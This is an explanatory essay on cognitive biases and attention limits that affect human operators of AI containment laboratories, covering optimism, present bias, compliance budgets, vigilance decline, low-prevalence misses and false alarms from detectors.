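Containment involves totals of this kind, such as the number of unpatched flaws or of standing exceptions to a rule. A laboratory might have 10 exceptions in force, grant 6 new ones a month and close 2. Suppose a new manager cuts the number of new exceptions to 4 a month. The laboratory still closes only 2 a month, so the total keeps growing and reaches 34 after a year. But a chart of new exceptions shows a drop of a third, and people who use the correlation heuristic will conclude that the laboratory is becoming safer.

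This evidence applies to engineers better than most psychology research does, because many of the students had engineering or science degrees. Professional experience may not help much either. Researchers gave such problems to people with medical training and found that their answers did not correlate with their age or length of education. But spending ten minutes with a graph in class is different from running a system for years. A program can also do the subtraction, though it is harder to get someone to ask for the total.

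### What the better mayors did

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave people a much larger system to run. In a study he later described in *The Logic of Failure*, 48 volunteers each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, an invented small town whose main employer was a watch factory. They could ask the experimenter for any information and order almost any measure, and a computer worked out the effects. Some towns prospered, while others ended up with debts and unemployment.

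Good and bad mayors came up with about the same number of theories of how the town worked, but the good ones tested theirs, while the bad ones tended to treat a first guess as established. Good mayors also asked more often why things happened, made more decisions for each goal and stayed with a problem longer, whereas bad ones switched topics as new problems appeared. People made some decisions without ever checking the results, which Dörner compares to firing cannonballs without looking where they land.

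His comparison does not prove that these habits caused success, since a mayor whose town is thriving has fewer emergencies and can more easily stay with one problem. Still, the habit of testing takes little effort to copy. An operator who links the test machine to the file server could write down what she expects the link to be used for, and set a date to check whether that is still true.

### How much control people think they have

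Sterman's players felt controlled by outside forces when their own orders were causing the swings. People can also overestimate their control. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer described people who expect to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. She predicted that this would happen when a game of chance has features of games of skill, such as choice, competition or personal involvement.

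In one of Langer's experiments, which Clark and Wohl (2021) review, people received a lottery ticket with three numbers. Some learned all three at once, and others learned one a day. Before the draw, Langer offered to exchange the ticket for one in another lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers day by day, 64 per cent kept their ticket, compared with 32 per cent of those who learned them all at once.

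Paul Presson and Victor Benassi pooled 53 experiments on the illusion of control in a 1996 meta-analysis. A later meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, gives an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that the average person in the group expected to feel more control scores higher than about 73 per cent of the comparison group.

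This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because averaging many experiments does not remove a flaw they share. Some of them measured how much control people felt they had, but others measured only how confident they were of winning, which can rise for other reasons. Keeping a ticket is also ambiguous, because people may just dread giving away one that later wins. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to confirm that letting people choose gives them an illusion of control. They concluded instead that the illusion rarely appears in well-controlled experiments, and that choice is not the cause when it does. Doubts had arisen much earlier. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, points to four experiments from 1995 that set out to replicate Langer's findings, and to signs that the effect is less robust than she implied.

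Some researchers suspect a more general problem, that people are bad at telling how much control they have. This would also fit the beer game. If so, people will tend to overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. Either error could do harm in a laboratory. An operator may trust a stop button because she has pressed it many times, though always on runs that were about to finish anyway. Another may not press it because she assumes that someone else is in charge.

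### Are people too optimistic about their own risks?

Unrealistic optimism is the tendency to expect a better future for oneself than the facts support. It differs from an illusion of control because people can be too hopeful about events they don't think they influence, such as an illness. Both differ from general overconfidence, which is being too sure of one's own judgement or abilities. For example, a forecaster who is 99 per cent certain of a disaster that never happens is overconfident but not optimistic.

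Neil Weinstein made the idea famous in 1980 by asking students how likely various events were to happen to them, compared with their fellow students. Later studies usually use a scale from −3, "much less likely", to +3, "much more likely". Individuals can be above or below average, but the group's answers should average zero. For bad events, the average is usually negative, so researchers concluded that people think they are safer than they are.

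Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that unbiased people can produce the same result. Their argument also applies to laboratories. Suppose 5 laboratories in 100 will suffer a serious breach, and each knows its own future. The 5 circle +3. The other 95 circle −1, because the average risk is 5 per cent and they are only slightly safer than that. The average answer is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.8. A researcher would report that the laboratories were too optimistic, even though every one of them was right. The average would be zero only if the 5 could answer +19, but the scale stops at 3.

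Small surveys make this worse. If 5 per cent of laboratories will have a breach, a random sample of 20 will include one of them on average. But there is a 36 per cent chance that the sample includes none, and only a 26 per cent chance that it includes more than one. No laboratory knows its future, but Harris and Hahn found the same distortion, in a weaker form, for people who know something about their own risk and reason correctly from it. For example, a laboratory whose machines have no network hardware can reasonably think it is safer than average.

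Rare good events can help to test this explanation. Truly optimistic people should think such events more likely for themselves than for others, but if the scale produces the effect, people should seem pessimistic about them, because most people will never experience them. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, asked 102 students at Cardiff University about 40 events, and chose many rare ones among the good events. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average was −0.32 for bad events, the usual sign of optimism, but −0.46 for good events, which looks like pessimism. The events' perceived frequency explained 58 per cent of the variation between them, and their desirability explained nothing further. Across five studies, Harris and colleagues found no optimism once they had controlled for the statistical problems.

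In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, Weinstein and other optimism researchers had already replied to the earlier critique. They argue that it mainly applies to one of four ways of measuring optimism, in which members of a group compare their own risk with the average, and that even there it is less damaging than it seems. Another way is to check one person's comparison with others against that person's actual risk. The other two set forecasts against an objective standard, either for one person or for a group. If 100 laboratories each put their own risk of a breach at 1 per cent and 5 of them have one, they were too optimistic as a group, and the choice of scale cannot explain the result. This is a good reply, but it reveals little about AI containment until someone collects such forecasts and outcomes. In *A Primer on Unrealistic Optimism*, Shepperd, Waters and colleagues (2015) also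 accept that optimism is not universal and is weaker for frequent events. The statistical explanation also predicts weaker optimism for frequent events.

In more recent experiments, participants estimate their risk of some misfortune, learn how common it really is, and estimate again. Many studies have found that people adjust more when the news is good. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three versions of the task with 300 people and neutral events, where no news is good or bad, and still found that people adjusted unevenly. That suggests a flaw in the method, but the dispute is still open. A year later, other researchers reanalysed the data, ran the original task with neutral events on new participants, and found no such pattern.

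Comparative surveys are therefore weak evidence that operators will overestimate their own safety. But operators could do so even without wishful thinking, because people can underestimate a rare harm they have never seen.

### Critch's list of biases in AI developers

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has applied several of these findings to people who build AI. In 2018 he drafted a section on cognitive biases for a long research agenda on human extinction risk from AI. He cut it because a prospective co-author feared that academic AI researchers would know too little cognitive science, and he later published it as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. Many psychological findings had failed to replicate by then, so he chose biases he believed had held up.

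According to Critch, developers might deploy a system without realising that nobody could stop it from transforming the world, or might realise this but wrongly believe that the system is compatible with human survival. He argues that without a mature science for assessing such systems, they would rely on intuition in either case. He expects five biases to distort that intuition: the illusion of control, insensitivity to scale, escalation of commitment, the mere-exposure effect and optimism bias.

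Two of the five effects he lists, the illusion of control and optimism, are now less well established than he implies. He calls the illusion of control extremely pertinent because an unstoppable AI would by definition mean a loss of human control. But people who overvalue a lottery ticket will not necessarily overrate their control of a computer system, and the effect itself is in doubt. He expects optimism to make developers think their own system is safer than other people's, or accept that it may harm some people but never themselves. He cites two meta-analyses of the optimism research but does not discuss Harris and Hahn's critique of it.

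Insensitivity to scale, or scope insensitivity, means that people's intuitive judgements hardly change when a quantity grows tenfold or a hundredfold. In a well-known American survey, separate groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. This would matter for a risk to billions of people, and Critch notes that it could make people overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it. The finding is partly disputed. The economist Richard Carson, whose 1997 review is among the works Critch cites, argued that people usually do offer more money for a larger benefit when the survey is well designed. These surveys also ask members of the public what they would pay, which is a different task from judging what a system might do, as developers have to.

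The mere-exposure effect has stronger support. People come to like things just from encountering them repeatedly, and a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found the effect robust and reliable. Critch suggests that developers who work with a system every day could come to believe that it is safe. The experiments are about liking, so this suggestion also assumes that liking a system leads developers to think it is safe. A developer can like a system and still know where it fails, and daily contact also helps people discover faults.

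Escalation of commitment needs the least extrapolation to apply to AI. It means continuing to invest in a failing course of action because one has already put so much into it. Critch cites general reviews of the subject and research by Mark Keil and colleagues on software projects. A team that has spent 18 months on a system that is hard to make safe may well keep patching it when it should start again with a safer design. Carrying on may sometimes be right, for example if finishing takes two months and starting again takes nine.

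Direct measurements would be better than any of these extrapolations, and a laboratory could make some itself. Before an outside team tests a container, each developer could write down the probability that it will hold. After a few dozen tests, the laboratory could compare the average forecast with the share of containers that held.

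## Postponing and skipping precautions

An operator can forecast a harm accurately and still not do the work that would prevent it, often while fully intending to do it later. Economists attribute much of this delay to present bias, the tendency to give immediate burdens and benefits extra weight over all later ones. Some security researchers reply that neglecting precautions is often sensible, because the precautions take more time and effort than they save. The two explanations call for different remedies, but a list of overdue tasks doesn't show which one applies.

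### A patch that is always worth installing next week

In the standard model of present bias, which Laibson (2018) presented in a lecture to economists, the value of a plan at time *t* is

*U*ₜ = *u*ₜ + *β*(*δu*ₜ₊₁ + *δ*²*u*ₜ₊₂ + *δ*³*u*ₜ₊₃ + …)

Each *u* is the benefit minus the cost in one period. The factor *δ* is ordinary discounting, which shrinks a benefit a little more with every period of waiting. The factor *β* shrinks all future benefits and costs by the same proportion. A person with *β* = 1 has no present bias.

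Suppose an operator has to install a patch that fixes a known flaw in the containment software. Installing it takes 10 units of effort and saves 15 units of trouble a week later. Her *β* is 0.6 and her *δ* is 1. Installing the patch today is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so she would rather not. Planning to install it next week is worth 0.6 × (−10 + 15) = +3, so she plans to. When next week arrives, the effort is immediate, so the first calculation applies again and she puts it off for another week. This repeats every week, so she never installs the patch even though she always plans to.

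Ordinary impatience has a different result. If her *β* were 1 and her *δ* 0.6, installing the patch today would still be worth −1, but planning it for next week would be worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.36 × 15 = −0.6. She would say that the patch wasn't worth the effort on either date, so she wouldn't promise to install it next week.

Economists call a present-biased person naive if she expects to keep to her plans and sophisticated if she knows that she won't. A sophisticated operator knows that she won't install the patch next week unless something holds her to it. She would give up as much as 3 units today for a commitment device, an arrangement that binds her later self, such as setting the machine to install the patch on Monday whatever she wants by then. Without such a device, self-knowledge isn't enough here, because installing today is worth −1, still worse than doing nothing. It can be enough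 when the bias is milder. With a *β* of 0.8, installing today is worth +2, and a sophisticated operator will do it at once because she realises that otherwise she never will. A naive operator will wait, because installing next week seems to be worth +4.

Many people do seem naive. In experiments on work and gym attendance, participants foresaw only a small part of the gap between their plans and what they later did. People also buy far fewer commitment devices than the model suggests they should want, which Laibson calls the commitment puzzle. He also discusses employers who impose discipline that workers would not choose for themselves. A laboratory could do the same. But binding people does not always work. In one experiment, many students chose to set themselves binding deadlines, but neither these deadlines nor those the researchers imposed made students finish more often or sooner.

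### Offering people a later date

People delay security tasks. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* tracked the real behaviour of 249 people, 63 of whom had accounts on websites that had suffered a breach. Only 33 per cent of the 63 changed their passwords, and only 13 per cent did so within three months of the announcement. Some may never have heard about the breach. In an online experiment with 1,386 people, *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) found that a warning about the consequences, together with instructions, made people slightly more likely to change a breached password.

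In *A Promise Is A Promise* (2019), Frik, Malkin and colleagues tested whether people would neglect such tasks less if they could choose a later time. They showed 734 Mac and Windows users a picture of a message asking them to do a security task, and asked what they would click. One group could only do the task now or dismiss the message for good. A second group could also ask for a reminder, and a third could instead pick a future time for the task. The table gives the share who would dismiss the message for good.

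| Task | Computer | Now or never | Reminder offered | Future time offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a security update | Windows | 81% | 39% | 57% |
| Install a security update | Mac | 60% | 15% | 34% |
| Turn on two-step login | Windows | 70% | 33% | 29% |
| Turn on two-step login | Mac | 64% | 34% | 58% |

Every difference from the first group is statistically significant except the fall from 64 to 58 per cent. When the task was to set up automatic backups, picking a future time made no reliable difference. One participant had nothing important enough to back up and another thought the message looked almost like an advertisement, and a more convenient date doesn't address doubts like these.

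In most cases, reminders reduced dismissals more than commitments did, but someone who asks for a reminder can ask for another when it comes. Some people who would otherwise have acted also chose to wait when they had the option. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 71 per cent of the people who already used automatic updates said they would turn them on at once if they didn't have them. Only 55 per cent said so when they could set the change for a week later.

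All these answers are about an imagined message, so they measure intentions rather than actions. *Protect Me Tomorrow* (2024) reports a series of online experiments in which more than 3,000 people could delay changing a compromised password. The option to delay raised the share willing to change it eventually and did not reduce the share who chose to change it immediately. Most of those who promised to change it later, or asked for a reminder, did change it.

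This is encouraging evidence for commitments, but it fits poorly with the view that present bias caused the delay. A naive procrastinator in the patch example would have promised to install the patch and then put it off again. Perhaps the promise made people follow through, or perhaps the first message had come at a bad moment. Of the people in Frik and colleagues' main experiment who chose to delay the update, 83 per cent gave inconvenient timing as the reason. If installing a patch causes 10 units of inconvenience in the middle of a job but only 4 in the evening, waiting until the evening is right for anyone, whatever their *β*.

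A laboratory also cannot easily measure an operator's *β* with a quick test about money. The same person can discount the future at different rates in different contexts, according to Sognen, Szekeres and Snekkenes (2024), who study how this discounting affects people's choice of security controls.

### When ignoring advice is the better choice

Herley (2009) of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who reject security advice are usually right to do so. Following the advice takes everyone some effort every day, while the attack it prevents harms only a few people a year.

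Herley's main example is phishing, in which criminals use a fake website to collect people's passwords. Experts advised users to study web addresses. Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year in direct losses, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for less than three minutes. So advice that takes each user longer than that per year costs more than it can save, even if it ends phishing.

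Victims lose time as well as money. Herley assumed that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users each year and that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out, which averages 0.0037 × 600 minutes = 2.22 minutes per user per year. Studying web addresses for one minute a day would take a user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. If time is worth twice the minimum wage, an hour from every American adult online is worth $2.6 billion. Herley complains that people who write security advice treat users' time as free.

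Herley's general rule is that advice is worth following only if

cost < Δ*p* × *H*

where Δ*p* is the amount by which the advice lowers the yearly chance of harm and *H* is the size of the harm. Advice that halved the risk of phishing would be worth about one minute a year. Herley thinks experts miss this because they talk about the worst case, which is *H*, while users care about the average, which is *p* × *H*. With phishing, the worst case is 270 times the average.

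The figures are old, and the total for phishing was Herley's own estimate, but the method does not depend on them. A more serious weakness is that he counts only the harm that occurs despite users' precautions. Some users in 2009 did take care, and if they hadn't, the harm from phishing would have been more than 2.22 minutes per person.

He also claims that users understand the risks better than experts do, but his figures don't show this. People who learn from experience tend to underweight rare harms they have not suffered. This does little damage when it leads them to ignore advice about phishing, but they will also ignore advice about a harm that is just as rare and a million times larger.

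### Where Herley's argument stops holding

Part of Herley's argument is that American banks refunded most victims of online fraud, so users gained almost nothing by protecting the money in their accounts. This gave users a reason to ignore security advice, but the banks still bore the loss. His phishing figures account for this because they compare total effort with total losses, including the banks'.

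Whether a laboratory check is worth doing can depend on whether the operator counts only her own time or everyone's. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking the test machine's connection takes 5 minutes and prevents a serious accident in 1 run out of 10,000. An accident would take up 40 hours of the operator's time in inquiries and repeated work, and 100,000 hours of other people's time. Each check then saves the operator an average of 14 seconds and saves everyone together about 10 hours. If she cares only about her own time, she is right to skip the check, even if her judgment is unbiased. A person who switches off an AI agent's approval prompts, which are requests to allow a single action before it runs, may be making a similar trade.

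Herley's calculation also depends on 180 million people taking the precaution, each with a modest loss to fear. If the laboratory does 500 runs a year, the checks take 42 hours in total, about one working week for one person. A precaution that would be absurd to ask of the whole population can take little time when only the few people who run a dangerous system have to follow it.

Herley's rule is also hard to apply when the possible harm is very large. He wants evidence of how often people suffer a harm before anyone asks them to guard against it. For an accident that has never happened, a laboratory has at most a record of runs without one. After 500 runs without the check and without an accident, the rule of three shows only that the risk is below about 3/500 per run. If an accident would lose 100,000 hours of work, the average loss could still be as high as 600 hours per run, so the record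 cannot show that a five-minute check takes more time than it saves.

But if a large enough *H* could justify any precaution, laboratories would accumulate useless ones. Herley's warning about worst cases applies to laboratories too. The term Δ*p* needs the most scrutiny. If a program already refuses to start the agent while a connection is open, an additional manual check lowers the risk only when the program fails, so it may be a waste of time even though an accident would be terrible.

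### A limited budget of effort

Useless precautions can also make people less likely to follow useful ones. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) propose that employees weigh the burden of a security rule against its benefits, and that their compliance falls once they reach the limit of the effort they will give. An organisation should therefore manage this effort as carefully as money and direct it to where compliance matters most. According to Herley, Beautement and colleagues found that people widely bypassed rules on handling data, such as a requirement to encrypt sensitive files on laptops.

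An operator might tolerate 30 minutes of precautions a day and already have 28. If the laboratory adds a safety form that takes 10 minutes, she has to cut 8 minutes to stay within her limit. She will probably keep the form, which her manager reads, and rush the connection check, which nobody sees. The laboratory would notice only that staff were completing the new form.

*Comply or die is dead* analysed the reasons 126 employees gave for not following their organisations' security policies, and identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. However, people explaining their own lapses have a motive to blame the rules.

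People may also stop trying because they think precautions are useless. Herley points out that a user who hears that an unpatched Windows computer is infected within 12 minutes may wonder whether basic precautions do any good. An operator who has used up her compliance budget may comply again when the laboratory removes a rule, but one who thinks precautions are useless first needs a reason to believe that her effort makes a difference.

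The budget is a metaphor with no unit of measurement, so a manager can explain any lapse afterward by saying that the operator's budget had run out. The idea is useful only if it yields predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One such prediction is that compliance should fall as demands add up over the day and recover with rest.

### Hand-washing over a shift

Hospitals have tested something close to this prediction. Cleaning hands before seeing a patient takes seconds, but a nurse may have to do it up to 100 times in a 12-hour shift, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. When a nurse skips it, the patient bears most of the harm, and the nurse will rarely learn which lapse caused an infection.

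Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, followed 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals through 13.7 million occasions that called for hand cleaning. Caregivers cleaned their hands about 43 per cent of the time in the first hour of a shift and 35 per cent in the last hour of a 12-hour shift. In the statistical model, compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. It fell faster when the work was more intense and was higher after a longer break between shifts.

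This fits a limited budget that rest restores. Present bias with a constant *β* would not by itself make hand cleaning decline during the day, unless cleaning also took more effort as the day went on. But the data are observational, and the last hour of a shift may differ from the first in ways other than tiredness.

The decline also accounts for only a small part of the neglect. A nurse whose compliance fell steadily from 43 to 35 per cent over 100 occasions would miss 61 of them, but she would miss 57 even if it stayed at 43 per cent. Shorter shifts might prevent a few of these omissions, but most must have another cause.

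Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death* reports that such a drop in hand-washing can lead to tens of thousands of deaths and billions of dollars in costs a year. This is an extrapolation, since Dai and colleagues measured hand-washing, not infections. Still, it illustrates how much a small omission can harm other people.

### Monitoring, and what happened when it stopped

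If staff skip a precaution because nobody is watching, monitoring should help. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 units in 42 hospitals that gave caregivers electronic badges that recorded when they used a hand-sanitiser dispenser. The units started using the badges at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the badges' effect from general trends.

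Compliance rose sharply, especially in units where it had already been relatively high. It kept improving until about the twentieth month, then slowly declined. After three years, according to UCLA Anderson Review, it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before monitoring began. The researchers calculated that at this rate the gain would take ten years to disappear.

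In the nine units that stopped individual monitoring, compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. The researchers suggest that the badges had displaced the caregivers' own motivation, so little of it remained once the badges were gone. If so, a laboratory that monitors its connection checks for a year and then stops because the figures look good could end up with worse compliance than if it had never started monitoring. But Staats and colleagues did not randomly assign units to stop. A unit may have stopped because of problems, such as poor management, that would have lowered compliance anyway.

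A laboratory might instead monitor in short bursts. *How much does an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system affect compliance*, from Becker's ASC Review, describes a trial in which researchers ran a monitoring system for four weeks at a time, at six-month intervals. Staff participation declined during each period but rose again at the start of the next. This is only weak evidence that a fresh start can restore some of the effect, because participating in a monitoring scheme doesn't guarantee clean hands.

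### How to tell bias from reasonable neglect

Suppose the operator has left the containment software unpatched for two months, which is common enough in ordinary organisations. Her supervisor could ask her to choose a date several weeks away to install the patch. If she thinks the patch isn't worth the effort, she has no reason to want to install it then either. If she is present-biased, she will readily choose a date and then let it pass, even though neither the patch nor her workload has changed.

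The operator may also name a day just to end the conversation. A better test is to ask her whether the machine can install the patch automatically on that day, with the same loss of working time. In the patch example, scheduling the installation this way changes the result for a present-biased operator from −1 to +3, so she should agree. If she thinks the patch is a waste of time at any date, she should object, and her reasons may be good ones.

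The supervisor could also replace one of her other security tasks for a month with ordinary work that takes equally long, so that she gains no free time. If she then installs the patch, the laboratory had probably been asking for more security effort than she was willing to give.

Finally, the supervisor can calculate Δ*p* × *H* twice, once with the operator's own losses and once with everyone's. If the patch isn't worth the effort even when everyone's losses count, the operator was right to leave it, and the laboratory should drop the requirement. But suppose that only 8 of the 15 units of trouble it saves are hers. Then even an operator without any present bias gets −10 + 8 = −2, whether she installs it today or next week, and reminders will not change her mind. The laboratory has to make the patch easier for her to install, give her a larger share of the benefit, or have someone else install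 it.

Automatic installation works whether a user is biased or acting in her own interest, as long as she leaves it on. Frik and colleagues cite research in which a third of participants had turned automatic updates off, and they were more likely to have had a bad experience with an earlier update.

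## Missing rare threats and ignoring repeated warnings

An operator who installs every patch and never skips a check can still look at an open connection and fail to notice it. People often use "fatigue" to describe several effects with different causes. Vigilance decline means that a person notices less as a watch goes on. The low-prevalence effect means that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it can affect someone who has just started a watch. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence, such as a warning that has so far always been false. A half-hour break can undo vigilance decline, but it doesn't make targets more common or warnings more reliable.

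### A clock hand that sometimes skips

In the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his results in 1948. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, people watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one a second. They had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes.

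Detection fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then more slowly until the end of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter written with tank crews in mind. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, people missed about 15 per cent of the signals at the start and 25 per cent by the end. In the other two, they missed about 30 per cent at first and later almost half.

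A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. A phone call urging people to try harder also improved it sharply. But telling people to expect more signals in an upcoming danger zone made no difference when Mackworth tried it. So an operator who knows that a run is dangerous may not watch it any better, and a laboratory would probably gain more by changing the person on watch every half hour.

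This applies most directly to someone watching a live display of an agent's actions. The connection check is a different task because the status line stays on screen until the operator has finished with it.

### Looking for tools in cluttered pictures

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied this kind of unhurried search in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). People looked for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

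*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises that Mackworth's signals lasted only an instant, whereas a medical image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. Boredom doesn't explain the misses either. In one experiment in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target at once and missed more of whichever kind was rarer, although the total number of targets stayed the same.

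People are much more likely to miss an item when it is extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in an airport-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. However, the players had little at stake and less practice at recognising the rarest items.

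Rare targets can also become easier to miss the longer people watch for them. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people who monitored a display for rare targets missed 40 per cent of them in the first two minutes and as many as 76 per cent in the final block. When targets were frequent, the miss rate fell from 29 per cent to about 17 per cent. Each block contained only two rare targets, so the figures for single blocks are rough.

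Some misses are accidental button presses. A person who has answered "no target" hundreds of times may press the button before she has finished looking. People caught many of these mistakes when researchers let them correct their previous answer. An operator who has typed "offline" 199 times could make the same mistake, and letting her change the last log entry before the agent starts is a simple remedy.

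### When missing more is the better rule

Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell targets from everything else, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before she reports a target. Suppose that each look at the status line gives the operator an impression of how much it resembles an open connection. Her impressions follow a bell curve around a low average when the machine is offline and around a higher average when the connection is open. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion is the point above which she reports "open". If she makes it stricter, she will raise fewer false alarms and miss more open connections, even though her sensitivity is unchanged.

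The best criterion depends on how common open connections are. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the connection is open. Before she looks, the odds that it is open are *p*/(1 − *p*). What she sees multiplies those odds by a ratio *L*, which is how many times likelier her impression would be with an open connection than with a closed one. To make as few errors as possible, she should report "open" when the resulting odds are better than even, so when

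*L* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

At a prevalence of 50 per cent, the threshold is 1. At 1 per cent it is 99, so she needs far stronger evidence.

If her *d*′ is 3 and she uses the best criterion, she misses 7 per cent of the open connections at 50 per cent prevalence and 51 per cent at 1 per cent prevalence. The people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment missed 7 and 30 per cent at the same prevalences. If their sensitivity was also about 3 throughout, they behaved at low prevalence as though their threshold were about 19, which is less strict than the rule recommends.

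But the rule assumes that both kinds of error cost the same. If they don't, the threshold becomes

*L* > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

The table compares two criteria over 10,000 checks in which the connection is open 100 times, again with a *d*′ of 3. Losses are given as multiples of the loss from one false alarm.

| Criterion | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
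|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (threshold 99) | 51 | 12 | 63 | about 51,300 |
| Lenient (threshold 1) | 7 | 661 | 668 | about 7,300 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the strict criterion does about a tenth as much harm overall as the lenient one. But on the test machine, a false alarm means checking the network settings again, while a miss could leave an agent with internet access. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, the strict criterion does seven times as much harm as the lenient one. An operator who weighs the evidence perfectly can still miss half of the open connections if she uses a criterion that is only suitable when misses do little harm.

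Experiments support the idea that people miss rare targets because they require more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they become less able to detect them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results.

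The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Operators rarely get such feedback, and without it the effect has disappeared in some tasks, including spotting road hazards. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how often operators miss threats just because the threats are rare.

As threats become rarer, people search less thoroughly in addition to applying a strict criterion. Eye-tracking studies of simulated baggage screening show that they look at fewer objects in each picture, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Similarly, an operator with four network settings to inspect might stop after two.

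Reminding people how much a target matters seems to do little. Wolfe says in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that we have surprisingly little voluntary control over this part of our behaviour. Payment does more, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although prevalence still affected people more than reward did.

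Vigilance decline may partly be the same adjustment happening during a single watch. People often start by expecting too many signals, then become stricter about what they report as they learn how few there are. This explanation fits an analysis of 30 studies described in *The vigilance decrement*. Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, falls as well. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report that the latest studies reliably find a stricter criterion for reporting signals and more lapses of attention, but not a loss of sensitivity. Learning how rare signals are can't be the whole explanation, because a half-hour break restored performance in Mackworth's test, and a break that short wouldn't make people forget what they had learned.

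### Filters that make the remaining attacks harder to spot

Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested the low-prevalence effect on email in 2018. Their participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Each participant at that rate received only three attacks, so the group result is weak evidence about any one person.

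Sawyer and Hancock call the consequence a prevalence paradox. As an automatic filter improves, people get worse at catching the attacks it lets through. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee receives 1,000 emails, 50 of which are attacks, and misses 10 per cent of the attacks, so 5 succeed. Her employer then installs a filter that removes 40 attacks. If she still missed 10 per cent of the rest, only 1 would succeed. But attacks now make up about 1 per cent of her email, and if their rarity raises her miss rate to 30 per cent, 3 will succeed. The filter is still worth having, but it reduces successful attacks by 40 per cent, not the 80 per cent expected if her miss rate had stayed the same.

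A laboratory that installs a program to detect open connections should expect something similar. The operator will see fewer open connections and will probably get worse at noticing the ones the program misses, so the laboratory can't estimate how often both will miss one by multiplying the program's miss rate by the operator's earlier miss rate.

### When almost every alarm is false

Automatic detectors have their own trouble with rare events. Suppose that a detector recognises 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of harmless events. In a million events, 100 are attacks. The detector catches 99 of them, but it also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless events. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 per cent. In general, if *h* is the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

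share of alarms that are right = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999. Catching more attacks hardly helps, because even if the detector caught all 100, 99 per cent of its alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

A person checking all these alarms at 10 minutes each would need about 1,680 hours, or 17 hours for every attack found. She would also be searching for a rare target, because only 1 alarm in 100 is genuine. When targets were that rare, Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30 per cent of them. If she wrongly dismissed 30 per cent of the genuine alarms, she and the detector together would catch 69 per cent of the attacks rather than 99 per cent.

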